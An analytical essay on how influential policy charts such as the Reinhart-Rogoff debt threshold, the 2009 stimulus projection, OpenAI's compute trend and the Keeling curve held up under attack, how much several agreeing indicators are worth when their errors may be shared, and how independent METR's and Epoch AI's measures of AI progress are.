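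Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, repeatedly tried and failed to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's result. According to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), Pollin, later his co-author, assumed Herndon was wrong and pushed back for about a month before he was convinced. In April 2013, Reinhart and Rogoff sent Herndon their spreadsheet, which showed why he had failed. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, put average growth at debt levels above the threshold at 2.2 percent, not −0.1 percent.

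They found three main problems. A spreadsheet formula covered only 15 of the 20 countries, and one of the missing five, Belgium, had 25 years of high debt. Reinhart and Rogoff had also left out early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, in which debt was high and growth was mostly good. And they gave each country the same weight, no matter how many years it had spent above the threshold. The effect is easiest to see in the numbers for the high-debt group:

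| Country | Years in the original | Growth in the original | Years after correction | Growth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0 | – | 5 | 3.8% |
| Belgium | 0 | – | 25 | 2.6% |
| Canada | 0 | – | 5 | 3.0% |
| Greece | 19 | 2.9% | 19 | 2.9% |
| Ireland | 7 | 2.4% | 7 | 2.4% |
| Italy | 10 | 1.0% | 10 | 1.0% |
| Japan | 11 | 0.7% | 11 | 0.7% |
| New Zealand | 1 | −7.9% | 5 | 2.6% |
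| United Kingdom | 19 | 2.4% | 19 | 2.4% |
| United States | 4 | −2.0% | 4 | −2.0% |
| **Average** | | **−0.1%** | | **2.2%** |

The original average gives each of seven countries equal weight, so one bad year in New Zealand, 1951, counts as much as 19 years in the United Kingdom. New Zealand's growth that year was actually −7.6 percent, but someone had copied the figure wrongly. Without New Zealand, the average for the other six countries would have been 1.2 percent. The corrected average gives every year the same weight.

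The spreadsheet error accounts for little of the gap between the −0.1 percent figure and the corrected one, though it became the famous part of the story and the World Economic Forum blamed it for the figure. Adding Belgium to the original seven countries and changing nothing else raises the average only to 0.3 percent. Most of the gap came from the missing years and the weighting, which are easier to defend than the spreadsheet error but harder to explain in a headline.

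Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error immediately but defended their other choices. They said they had not yet fully checked the early postwar data when they wrote the paper. They had weighted countries equally so that one country with decades of high debt would not dominate. That aim is reasonable, because 19 years in one country are not 19 independent tests, but it hardly justifies giving so much weight to a single year. They also noted that the corrected figures still showed slower growth above the threshold, 2.2 percent against 3.2 percent in the group just below it. Their original paper had reported a similar gap of about one percentage point between medians. Nine months later, Pollin (2014) was still answering objections in *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication*.

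The correction left a modest difference in growth but removed the sharp drop at debt of 90 percent of GDP. Politicians had needed that drop to present a long-term concern about debt as an emergency. The remaining difference doesn't show that debt slows growth, because a recession shrinks GDP and so raises the debt ratio even without new borrowing. The low growth figure for the United States also comes from the years after the Second World War, when military production collapsed.

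There is little sign that governments changed course because of the correction. Osborne announced another £11.5 billion of cuts in June 2013, two months after it appeared. In the United States, automatic spending cuts had begun in March, and Congress softened them only in December. In May, the European Commission proposed giving France and Spain two more years to reduce their deficits, but this may not have been a response to the correction, since Spain had already received extra time in 2012 and much of the eurozone was in recession. Osborne's program dated from 2010, when worries about the bond market and the new government's promises also gave him reasons for it. Many who cited the paper probably found it convenient but did not depend on it.

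### The unemployment projection

On January 10, 2009, ten days before Barack Obama took office, incoming officials Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein published an estimate of how a stimulus package would affect jobs. Their chart showed one curve for unemployment with the plan, peaking at about 8 percent in 2009, and another without it, peaking at about 9 percent in 2010. The gap between the curves was the case for the plan. By the next day, the economics blog post *Estimated Impact of “American Recovery and Reinvestment Plan”* (Econbrowser, 2009) had reproduced the chart.

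In February, Congress passed a stimulus worth $787 billion, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Estimates of Job Creation from the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act*. Romer and Bernstein had assumed a package of just over $775 billion, so opponents could fairly compare their projection with what followed. Within months, unemployment rose above even the level they had projected without a stimulus, and it reached 10.1 percent in October.

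Republicans publicized the failed projection. A House Ways and Means Committee press release, *As Romer/Bernstein Report Reaches Its First Birthday* (2010), called it a "now infamous document" and used it to argue against a second stimulus bill. The Senate Finance Committee (2010) published a version of the chart that laid actual unemployment over the two curves and credited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The government's monthly jobs figures were enough to refute the projection, without anyone having to find a mistake in a spreadsheet.

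They refuted only part of it, however. The projection combined a baseline, the unemployment rate without a stimulus, with an estimate of the stimulus's effect:

unemployment with the plan = baseline − effect

Romer and Bernstein predicted that unemployment at the end of 2010 would be 8.8 percent without the stimulus and 7.0 percent with it. It was actually about 9.6 percent. If the stimulus did nothing, unemployment would have been the same without it. If the stimulus lowered unemployment by the 1.8 points they had predicted, the rate without it would have been about 11.4 percent. The unemployment rate alone can't show which is right, so the opponents' chart proved that the forecast was wrong but not that the policy had failed.

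Other evidence suggests that most of the error was in the baseline. The economy was shrinking much faster in late 2008 than the first official figures showed, and unemployment was already close to 9 percent by April 2009, before the government had spent much of the money. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that makes forecasts for Congress, made a similar mistake in January 2009, when it projected 9.0 percent unemployment for 2010 without a stimulus. The two forecasts agreed because both relied on the same early data.

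The evidence on the stimulus's effect is weaker. In its second quarterly report, the Council of Economic Advisers (2010) estimated that the stimulus had added 1.5 to 2 million jobs by the end of 2009, but Romer headed the council. The CBO later estimated that the act had lowered unemployment by 0.7 to 1.9 points at the end of 2010. Romer and Bernstein's figure of 1.8 points is near the top of that range. Both organizations relied largely on economic models, so their estimates do not directly test whether the models work.

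Critics had attacked the models before there were any results. The Joint Economic Committee's *Romer and Bernstein Analysis of Stimulus Effects* (February 2, 2009) objected that the models relied on rules of thumb from very different times, and that Romer and Bernstein's analysis provided no useful standard for measuring the results. Critics soon used the chart as that standard, which proved much more effective than objecting to the models.

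Romer and Bernstein had warned that the uncertainty was unusually large, and a note under their chart mentioned that some private forecasters expected 11 percent unemployment without action. The chart's two curves showed neither warning. The stimulus survived because Congress had passed it before the projection failed. No second package of that size followed, but the Republicans' victory in the 2010 House elections, fears about debt and the slow recovery explain this at least as well as the chart does.

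### AI and Compute

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) showed that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, an increase of more than 300,000-fold. Moore's law, a doubling every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase. OpenAI concluded that, as long as the trend continued, it was worth preparing for systems "far outside today's capabilities". Its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, went further, arguing from the trend that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work, might plausibly be near.

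The first objections accepted the data. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked what would happen if the growth in compute continued. Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows 11.5-fold a year. Even if the cost of a calculation halved every two years, the cost of the largest run would rise about eightfold a year. A $10 million run in 2018 would lead to a run of more than $40 billion in 2022, so the trend could not last long.

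Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the same data could support the opposite conclusion. If recent progress had required so much more computing power, each unit of it was producing less progress than people had assumed. Progress might then slow once budgets stopped growing so fast. The chart can't settle whether this reading or Brockman's is right, because it shows how much computing power went into AI systems, not what they could do.

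Researchers who later assembled larger collections of AI systems found slower growth, with estimated doubling times of 6.2 months for 2012 to mid-2021 and 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022. Part of the difference comes from the later years, and part may come from the choice of systems, because picking the biggest runs at every date can make the line steeper. OpenAI had picked well-known results that used a lot of computing power for their time, while the larger collections also included papers that were important or widely cited.

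Revising the doubling time from 3.4 to 6.2 months cuts the implied growth over five years from about 200,000-fold to about 800-fold. Anyone who had planned on the first figure would have overestimated growth by a factor of about 250. No legislator held a hearing about the revision. OpenAI had asked people to prepare without tying the number to a particular law, and the people who revised it were mostly researchers who also thought AI was advancing quickly. The call to prepare has held up well, because AI systems went far beyond what they could do in 2018, even though computing power grew much more slowly than OpenAI's trend line implied.

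### The Keeling curve

The record of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, which Steinhardt held up as a model for AI, is at least as famous as any of these charts. Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography started it in 1958. Since then, the concentration has risen from about 315 parts per million to more than 420, with a small fall and rise each year as plants grow and decay.

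An instrument on Mauna Loa measures CO2 directly. According to the Scripps CO2 Program's *Atmospheric CO2*, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) began its own measurements there in the 1970s, and the two organizations have kept independent records ever since. Scripps also fills flasks with air at Mauna Loa and analyzes them in California to check the instrument. Scripps has 11 active stations between the Arctic and the South Pole, all as far as possible from vegetation and fossil fuel burning. The South Pole record goes back to 1957, and its early data were good enough to show a rise within a year or so.

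Repeating a measurement with the same faulty equipment would prove little. For example, the reference gases that laboratories use to set their instruments could introduce the same error everywhere. National measurement institutes regularly compare their reference gases to prevent this, according to NOAA's *How CO2 is Measured*.

Critics of the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record object that Mauna Loa is a volcano, and volcanoes emit carbon dioxide. Skeptical Science, a website that answers arguments against climate science, replies that the wind usually carries the volcanic gas away. When it doesn't, the readings jump in a recognizable way, and researchers can remove them. Stations far from any volcano show the same rise, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on removing those readings. When an eruption cut off the observatory in November 2022, NOAA continued the measurements on a neighboring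 mountain.

Researchers can reanalyze the data behind the hockey stick and the debt threshold, or find new proxies, but they can't repeat the measurements elsewhere because there is only one 12th century and one postwar economic history to measure.

Even so, the curve has not settled what governments should do. Emissions kept growing for decades while almost everyone accepted the measurement.

### What the cases have in common

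| Chart | Type of error | Independent support | Political demand | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey stick | Faulty statistical step, heavy reliance on a few trees | Strong for recent centuries, weaker for earlier ones | Very high on both sides | Unusual recent warming, but not the certainty about 1998 |
| 90 percent debt threshold | Spreadsheet error, missing years, weighting | Some for slower growth, little for a cliff | High among supporters of spending cuts | A modest difference in growth |
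| Unemployment projection | Forecast from a wrong baseline | Model estimates of the stimulus's effect | High on both sides | Probably a positive effect on jobs |
| AI and Compute | Choice of systems and a short period | Larger datasets agree on rapid growth | Low | Rapid growth, but not the 3.4 months |
| Keeling curve | None of importance | Other stations and a second team | High | The measured rise |

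The precise claims held up worst. The warmest single year, the 90 percent cliff, the 8 percent peak and the 3.4-month doubling time made their charts memorable, but all lost their support. The broader claims behind them mostly survived in a weaker form. METR's seven-month doubling time has already lost its support too, although the growth it described has continued.

The attention an attack received depended more on political interest than on the size of the error. OpenAI's estimate was off by a factor of 250 after five years and caused no scandal, while a mistake that barely changed the hockey stick led to congressional letters, two reviews and a hearing. The possible errors in METR's chart are most like those in AI and Compute, because the slope depends on which systems and years an analyst includes. But Sanders and the White House have both used METR's chart, so attacks on it are likely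 to be more like those on the hockey stick.

Openness also mattered. No outsider saw Reinhart and Rogoff's working spreadsheet for three years, and by then finance ministers had cited its result. Mann's team was slow to release its computer code, which let critics present an ordinary statistical argument as exposing something hidden. METR publishes much of its data and announced its own calculation error in March 2026, so an opponent who finds a flaw is less likely to be the first to reveal it.

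There is no good evidence that the attack reversed a policy in any of the four disputed cases. Kyoto took effect, the spending cuts continued, the stimulus money went out, and no law had been based on AI and Compute. Large policies usually have several groups behind them and are hard to undo, so this may be due more to politics than to the charts. An attack could have a greater effect on a policy that nobody has adopted yet, such as Sanders's moratorium. The nearest example is the lack of a second stimulus, for which the chart was only one of several possible causes.

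These cases are also a selected sample, because people remember them for charts that became famous and, in most cases, then controversial. Many other charts probably misled a committee without anyone checking them, and some may have failed so quickly that their policies never got started. Critics must also have attacked some sound charts without anyone noticing. Since none of those appear here, the cases can illustrate how an attack works but can't show how often one succeeds. A fairer test would take every chart in, say, ten years of official policy summaries, whether or not it later became controversial, and follow what happened to each.

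## When are several indicators stronger evidence than one?

Other stations support the Mauna Loa record with their own instruments, while some of the temperature reconstructions that support the hockey stick share data. AI indicators could resemble either case, depending on whether they are likely to be wrong for the same reasons.

### Why agreement counts

The philosopher William Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if several independent ways of measuring or deriving it agree. People trust that a table is real because they can see it, touch it and hear a knock on it, and few illusions would fool all those senses in the same way. Agreement between AI indicators would be convincing for a similar reason. One benchmark might show rapid progress because its tasks happen to suit AI systems, but several unrelated measures are unlikely to all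 be wrong in the same direction.

Several indicators are stronger evidence than one only if their errors are at least partly independent. The errors of two indicators are independent if learning that one indicator is wrong gives no reason to think the other is wrong too. The readings themselves don't have to be independent. Two good thermometers are useful because both respond to the temperature, which also makes their readings agree.

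Claveau and Grenier point out in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that independence comes in degrees. If a research team repeats an experiment with different equipment, its two results share fewer possible errors than if it had used the same equipment. Results from two teams using different equipment would share fewer still, but both teams might rely on the same mistaken assumption.

Two methods that look different are therefore not enough. Stegenga and Menon argue in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that evidence can come from different materials, assumptions or theories without being probabilistically independent. For example, two rival groups could write benchmarks with no tasks in common, but both benchmarks would exaggerate progress if AI companies had trained their systems heavily on both types of task.

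### Three indicators without a shared error

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI capability is rising fast. Each available indicator shows a rapid trend with probability 0.8 if capability is rising fast and 0.2 if it is not. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if capability is rising fast / probability of the evidence if it is not)

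A 20 percent belief corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. One indicator that shows the trend multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The new odds are 1, which correspond to a belief of 50 percent.

If the errors are independent, the official can multiply the odds by 4 again for each further indicator. Three indicators, each wrong a fifth of the time, multiply the odds by 4³, or 64, and raise them from 1/4 to 16. The official's belief in the claim therefore rises from 20 percent to 16/17, or about 94 percent.

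### Three indicators with a shared error

Now suppose there is also a 30 percent chance of a shared error, a flaw common to all the indicators. If the flaw exists, every indicator shows a rapid trend no matter what capability is doing. If it doesn't, the indicators behave as before. All three can then show the trend either because of the flaw or without it:

- if capability is rising fast: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8³ = 0.658
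- if it is not: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2³ = 0.306

The ratio is only 2.15, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.54 and the belief from 20 percent to about 35 percent. For one indicator, the same calculation gives probabilities of 0.86 and 0.44, so the ratio is 1.95 and the belief rises to about 33 percent. The second and third indicators together add about two percentage points.

The damage comes mostly from the sharing. If each indicator instead had its own separate 30 percent chance of such a flaw, every single indicator would be exactly as unreliable as before, but three of them would raise the belief to 65 percent:

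| Indicators, all showing the trend | No such flaw | A separate 30% chance of a flaw in each | A 30% chance of one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 49% | 36% |
| 3 | 94% | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 88% | 31% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 99.5% | 24% |

In the last column, the belief falls after the second indicator, even though every new indicator shows the trend. Without the flaw, an indicator misses a real trend a fifth of the time, so ten indicators would all show it only about 11 percent of the time. When all ten do, the flaw is the more likely explanation. The official's estimate of the probability that the flaw exists rises from 30 percent to about 80 percent after three agreeing indicators and 95 percent after ten.

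Even a much smaller risk of shared error, 5 percent, lowers the belief supported by three agreeing indicators from 94 percent to 70 percent. Someone who wants to be very confident because several indicators agree therefore has to rule out even unlikely shared errors. Lehtinen (2024) similarly argues in *Derivational Robustness and Independence* that agreement between scientific models can raise confidence a little without full independence, but that high confidence requires showing that every false assumption is independent.

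### Twelve models with the same mistakes

Wimsatt describes how agreement among models of group selection misled biologists. Group selection is the idea that a trait can spread because it helps whole groups survive and reproduce, even if it harms the individuals that have it. By the late 1970s, biologists had built a dozen mathematical models of it, and almost all implied that it would rarely matter in nature.

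The biologist Michael Wade then tested group selection on flour beetles in the laboratory. It was strong, and over a wide range of conditions it overwhelmed individual selection in the opposite direction. Wade went back to the twelve models and found five assumptions that many of them shared. Every model made at least three, and five models made all of them. All five assumptions were unrealistic, and each made group selection look weaker. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they produce new groups, although differences in reproduction have a much larger effect.

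The biologists who built the models included both supporters and skeptics of group selection, so a shared wish for the same conclusion can't explain why the models agreed. Wimsatt thinks the biologists had all learned the same habits of simplification, such as treating a group as merely a collection of individuals. A thirteenth model with the usual assumptions would probably have agreed with the other twelve. An experiment on beetles showed that this agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed, though it didn't show how important group selection is in the wild.

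The same could happen with AI indicators. If an AI company, a university and a nonprofit each build a benchmark, they are unlikely to share a motive for exaggerating progress. But they may all choose tasks that a computer can score, because such tasks are cheaper to run.

### Does more variety always help?

Many philosophers of science once assumed that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence, other things being equal. This is called the variety-of-evidence thesis. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), Bovens and Hartmann used a model to show that the thesis can fail.

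In their model, an instrument either works perfectly or gives positive results at random. In one example, the starting belief in the hypothesis is 50 percent, each instrument has a 20 percent chance of working, and a broken instrument gives a positive result 20 percent of the time. Two positive results from the same instrument raise the belief to 80 percent, while one positive result from each of two instruments raises it only to 77 percent.

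The reason is that a broken instrument would seldom give two positive results in a row. The repetition therefore increases trust in the instrument, from 20 percent to about 76 percent. With two instruments, trust in each reaches only about 46 percent. If r is the chance that an instrument works and a is the chance that a broken one gives a positive result, two instruments are better only when

(1 − a) × (1 − r) < 1/2

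In the example, the left side is 0.64, so one instrument wins.

This result is correct, but it assumes that broken instruments give random answers. A benchmark whose tasks are too easy will instead exaggerate progress every time someone runs it. Repeating the test shows that the score is stable, but not whether the tasks are suitable.

Claveau (2013) raised this objection to the model in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, and assumed instead that an unreliable source is biased and always gives the same answer. Under this assumption, two fully independent sources always support a claim more strongly than one source used twice. Claveau still found exceptions when sources were only partly independent, but only if they were at least 82 percent likely to be unreliable.

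Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, traced those exceptions to Claveau's way of measuring partial independence, which could produce impossible probabilities. Those exceptions disappeared when Landes used a simpler measure that varies linearly from full dependence to full independence. Landes doesn't consider the thesis vindicated, because the exceptions Bovens and Hartmann found remain.

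Exceptions also occur with fairly trustworthy sources. In an example from Claveau and Grenier, a source has a 75 percent chance of being reliable and tests two different predictions of a hypothesis. The first positive result raises belief in the hypothesis from 50 to 79 percent, but the second lowers it to 67 percent. Each prediction has only a 33 percent chance of coming true even if the hypothesis is right, so two successes look suspicious. The estimated chance that the source is biased toward positive results rises from 8 percent to 39 percent after the first result and 67 percent after the second. If the source had tested the first prediction again instead, belief in the hypothesis would have stayed at 79 percent.

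The same effect lowers the belief in the last column of the table above. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". In their example, though, both results come from one possibly biased source, and testing different things doesn't help much if the bias affects everything that source reports.

Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, consider less extreme errors. In their medical example, even an honest study is sometimes wrong, and a company's sponsorship makes a favorable result more likely but not certain. Whether two studies from separate sources are better evidence than two from the same source depends on whether honest or biased results are more informative. Separate sources are better when biased results are less informative, as one would normally expect them to be.

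The rule of thumb is therefore safer for AI indicators than the list of exceptions might suggest. Critics mostly say that these indicators are biased toward showing rapid progress, not that they are random, and a biased indicator is less informative than a sound one. When indicators are equally good individually, their agreement is stronger evidence if their possible errors have different causes. Such agreement is called convergent evidence.

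### Choosing the next indicator

Schupbach, another philosopher, finds the usual definitions of diverse evidence unsatisfactory and proposes one based on explanation. In practice, someone choosing an indicator can ask what else could explain the results so far, then look for an indicator that this other explanation would not affect.

In the worked example, three agreeing indicators with a 30 percent chance of a shared error gave a belief of 35 percent. A fourth indicator with the same possible flaw would lower it to 33 percent. A fourth that is no more accurate than the others, but could not have the flaw, would multiply the odds by 4 and raise the belief to 68 percent. One indicator of each type would give 66 percent, so the other two that might share the flaw add almost nothing.

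### How many indicators are there really?

We can also describe the effect of shared errors by counting how many independent indicators would give as much information as a group of dependent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that this number is smaller than the number of dependent estimates in the group.

Suppose n indicators each estimate the same quantity, such as a growth rate, and someone averages them. Their errors have the same variance, σ², which measures how widely the errors are spread. The correlation between two errors runs from 0, if they have no tendency to move together, to 1, if they always move together by the same amount. If the average correlation is r, then

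variance of the average's error = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With independent errors, r is 0 and the variance is σ²/n, so averaging more indicators steadily reduces the error. With correlated errors, the reduction is only as large as it would be for this many independent indicators:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five indicators with a correlation of 0.8 count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2. Adding more barely helps:

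| Number of indicators | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.22 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

If the errors of any two indicators have a positive correlation of r, the effective number of independent indicators can't exceed 1/r, however many there are. Two indicators with independent errors are therefore stronger evidence than a hundred whose errors have a correlation of 0.8.

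The correlation between the indicators' errors, r, is hard to estimate because calculating an error requires knowing the true value, which nobody knows for AI capability. The correlation between the indicators' readings is easy to calculate but misleading, because any two measures of a technology that keeps improving will rise together. Comparing the indicators also can't reveal an error that raises all of them by the same amount. An estimate of r therefore has to rely partly on knowledge of the indicators' design, such as whether they use the same tasks or human baselines.

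### Parallel support and chains

More evidence makes a conclusion more secure only if each piece supports the same claim. In a chain of reasoning, each added step is another way to be wrong, because every step has to hold. Wimsatt opens with the philosopher Charles Peirce's advice that an argument should resemble a cable of many slender fibers rather than a chain.

If each of m steps has an independent probability p of failing, then

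- a chain holds with probability (1 − p)^m
- m parallel arguments, any one of which would be enough, all fail with probability p^m

If each of three steps has a 20 percent chance of failing, a chain that needs all three holds 51 percent of the time. Three parallel arguments with the same failure rate all fail less than 1 percent of the time. Wimsatt notes that a chain of argument is usually weaker than its weakest link, because the other links can fail too.

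Most arguments for AI policy combine both structures. Several indicators may support the claim that capability is rising fast, but that claim is itself one link in a longer argument. Suppose the official gives these probabilities, each on the assumption that the earlier links hold:

| Link | With one indicator | With three independent indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Capability is rising fast | 50% | 94% |
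| The trend will continue long enough to matter | 70% | 70% |
| AI at that level would do serious harm | 60% | 60% |
| The proposed policy would reduce the harm | 70% | 70% |
| **The whole chain** | **15%** | **28%** |

The two extra indicators nearly double the strength of the argument, but further ones would add almost nothing, because even certainty about the first link would raise the total only to 29 percent. Better evidence of harm that raised the harm link from 60 to 90 percent would bring the total to about 42 percent. These percentages are not the probability that the policy is a good idea, since there may be other reasons for it.

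We can tell the structures apart by removing one piece of evidence and checking whether the argument still holds. Sanders's points about jobs would still hold without METR's trend, but Bengio's five-year forecast would not.

The distinction also helps predict how many results should lose support when an assumption is successfully challenged. Wimsatt explains that when an assumption fails, the results that depend on it lose their support, and so do the results that depend on those. The collapse stops at any result with independent support. A shared error lets it go further, because indicators that seem to provide separate support then all rest on one assumption. In the worked example, all three indicators depend on the unstated assumption that the flaw is absent.

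### What disagreement can teach

An indicator that doesn't fit the argument can be the most useful one advocates have, though they may be tempted to leave it out. Suppose two of the three indicators in the worked example show a rapid trend and one does not. The shared flaw would have made all three show it, so the official can rule the flaw out. The two indicators that show the trend each multiply the odds by 4, and the third divides them by 4. The official's belief is then 50 percent, compared with 35 percent when all three show the trend.

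Real shared errors are rarely as complete as in this example, and an indicator that differs from the rest may be free of an error that affects them. But the example shows why perfect agreement between noisy measures should sometimes raise suspicion.

Disagreement between indicators can also help reveal what is wrong with one of them. Wimsatt argues that if two instruments are measuring the same thing and give different results, the difference must come from how they interact with it. Researchers can learn about both instruments by investigating the difference, and then correct their estimate. Or they may discover that the instruments were measuring different things. How much they can learn depends on how well they already understand the instruments.

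Epoch AI, for example, found an acceleration in three measures but not in WeirdML V2, the test without outside tools. If all four measured one general capability, at least one result would have to be wrong. But they may all be right if they measure different things, and researchers can test whether they do.

Averaging can hide such information. Wimsatt gives the example of scientists who sharpened pictures of Mars by combining many images. Random noise differed from one image to the next and canceled out, while the planet's fixed features became clearer. But Mars's moon Deimos was in a different place in each image, so the procedure removed it too. The scientists could recover it only because they knew it was there and adjusted the program to look for it. Averaging AI indicators may similarly remove a real difference between, say, programming and office work.

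### The cost of a weak indicator

A weak indicator might show a rapid trend with probability 0.55 if capability is rising fast and 0.45 if it is not. Seeing that trend multiplies the odds of a fast rise by only 1.22. Added to three strong, independent indicators, it raises the official's belief in a fast rise from 94 to 95 percent.

An advocate who includes an indicator that adds only one percentage point still has to defend it. If a critic discredits it, the official's belief should fall by that one point, but it could reasonably fall much further if the other indicators might have the same flaw. Suppose the official had put the chance of a shared error at 5 percent and now puts it at 30 percent. Three agreeing indicators then support a belief of 35 percent, not 70. The weaker evidence justifies this drop, whether or not audiences also tend to judge a case by its weakest argument.

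A bad indicator may also make the official wonder how the advocate chose the good ones. Suppose the advocate had ten independent indicators to choose from, and would have presented three that showed a rapid trend whenever at least three did. If capability were rising fast, at least three would almost certainly show that trend, but there would also be a 32 percent chance of this if it were not. Seeing those three should then raise the official's belief that capability is rising fast to about 44 percent, less than a single indicator chosen in advance would.

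## How independent are the available AI indicators?

Nearly every published measure of AI progress has something in common with METR's chart. Most benchmarks use tasks that a computer can score, many concentrate on programming and mathematics, and several other measures come from the companies whose systems they describe. An error caused by one of these features would affect every indicator that has it, so a dozen indicators might provide only as much evidence as three or four independent ones.

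### Time horizons in other fields

METR made the closest comparison itself. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks instead of running new tests. Most published results are a single percentage, which isn't enough to estimate both parameters of the success curve. In those cases METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as on its own tasks (b = 0.6) and worked out which time horizon would produce the published score.

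In science questions, contest mathematics and programming, time horizons were about 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months, close to the four-month doubling on METR's tasks since 2024. Time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or roughly two years at four months each.

Self-driving was the exception, with a doubling time of about 20 months. It was also the only field in which METR used real-world results rather than a benchmark. One case can't show that benchmarks exaggerate progress in general, but it is some evidence that they do.

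The time-horizon method didn't work for video understanding. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4 percent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from those scores gives a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which mostly reflects that questions about longer videos aren't much harder.

These results make it unlikely that the trend is peculiar to METR's own tasks, since other people wrote most of the benchmarks. They are much weaker evidence against errors that benchmarks share. METR expects all benchmarks to be easier than real work, because their tasks are cheap to run and score, so companies can train on similar ones. People may also tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. Some of the human times are also rough. For one set of contest problems, a METR researcher who had taken the exam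 several times estimated how long students should spend on each question.

Much of the recent growth in AI time horizons seems to depend on systems working through a problem step by step. In a measurement from June 2026, time horizons doubled only about once a year when systems had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, while ordinary time horizons grew several times faster.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

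The Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on around 50 benchmarks, is probably the best-known alternative to METR's chart. A plain average of the benchmark scores wouldn't work, because few systems have been tested on all of them and an average would favor those tested on the easy ones.

Epoch AI uses item-response theory, the method from school testing that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's data, but treats each benchmark as one test question. The model is

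expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker systems from stronger ones. Epoch AI estimates all three at once by finding the values that best explain the known scores. Two systems that have never taken the same benchmark can still be compared if other systems link their results.

With α = 1, a system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Adding one, two or three units of capability raises the score to 73, 88 or 95 percent. In this model, the seven-point rise from 88 to 95 therefore represents as much progress as the 23-point rise from 50 to 73. That is a reasonable assumption, but a different curve would space the systems differently.

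The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary too. Epoch AI once gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it about 150. So a system scoring 150 isn't 20 percent more capable than one scoring 125, and the index has no doubling time.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that annual growth in the best score almost doubled, from about 8 points over one two-year period to about 15 over the next. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024 and considers it consistent with a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

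### Did both trends bend for the same wrong reason?

Gregory Lewis, who argued that AI capability has no natural unit, thinks this agreement may be very weak evidence. Around 2024, developers introduced reasoning models, which they train to work through problems at length, and researchers produced many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. These benchmarks tested what the new models did best, which could by itself make the index rise faster.

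Suppose AI systems improve by 12 points a year at reasoning and by 4 points a year at everything else. An index that weights the two equally rises by 8 points a year. If three quarters of the benchmarks later test reasoning, the index rises by 10 points a year, even though the systems are improving at the same rates as before. Epoch AI's model doesn't assign weights so directly, but a changing mix of benchmarks can affect it in a similar way. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 separate systems about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, which is what we would expect if the changing mix had this effect.

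Lewis finds a similar divide in METR's tasks. The easiest quarter are mostly single actions that take seconds, while most of the others require many actions in a row. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time. At 99.5 percent per step, it completes the task 61 percent of the time. That half-point improvement would barely change scores on the single-action tasks. Steady progress could therefore look like an acceleration when systems move from the short tasks to the long ones. He finds that scores on METR's tasks do start rising faster near that point.

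WeirdML V2 is the one measure in which Epoch AI found no acceleration. That fits this account, because WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark whose mix of tasks doesn't change in the same way. But it is only one case, and Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive.

The pseudonymous analyst nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, tests for a shared artifact by separating the companies. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's systems, which then took the lead. Anthropic's systems did not accelerate until late 2025. If the index were stretched at a certain date or level of capability, Anthropic's systems should have sped up when they reached it. They did not, which rules out the simplest version of a shared artifact.

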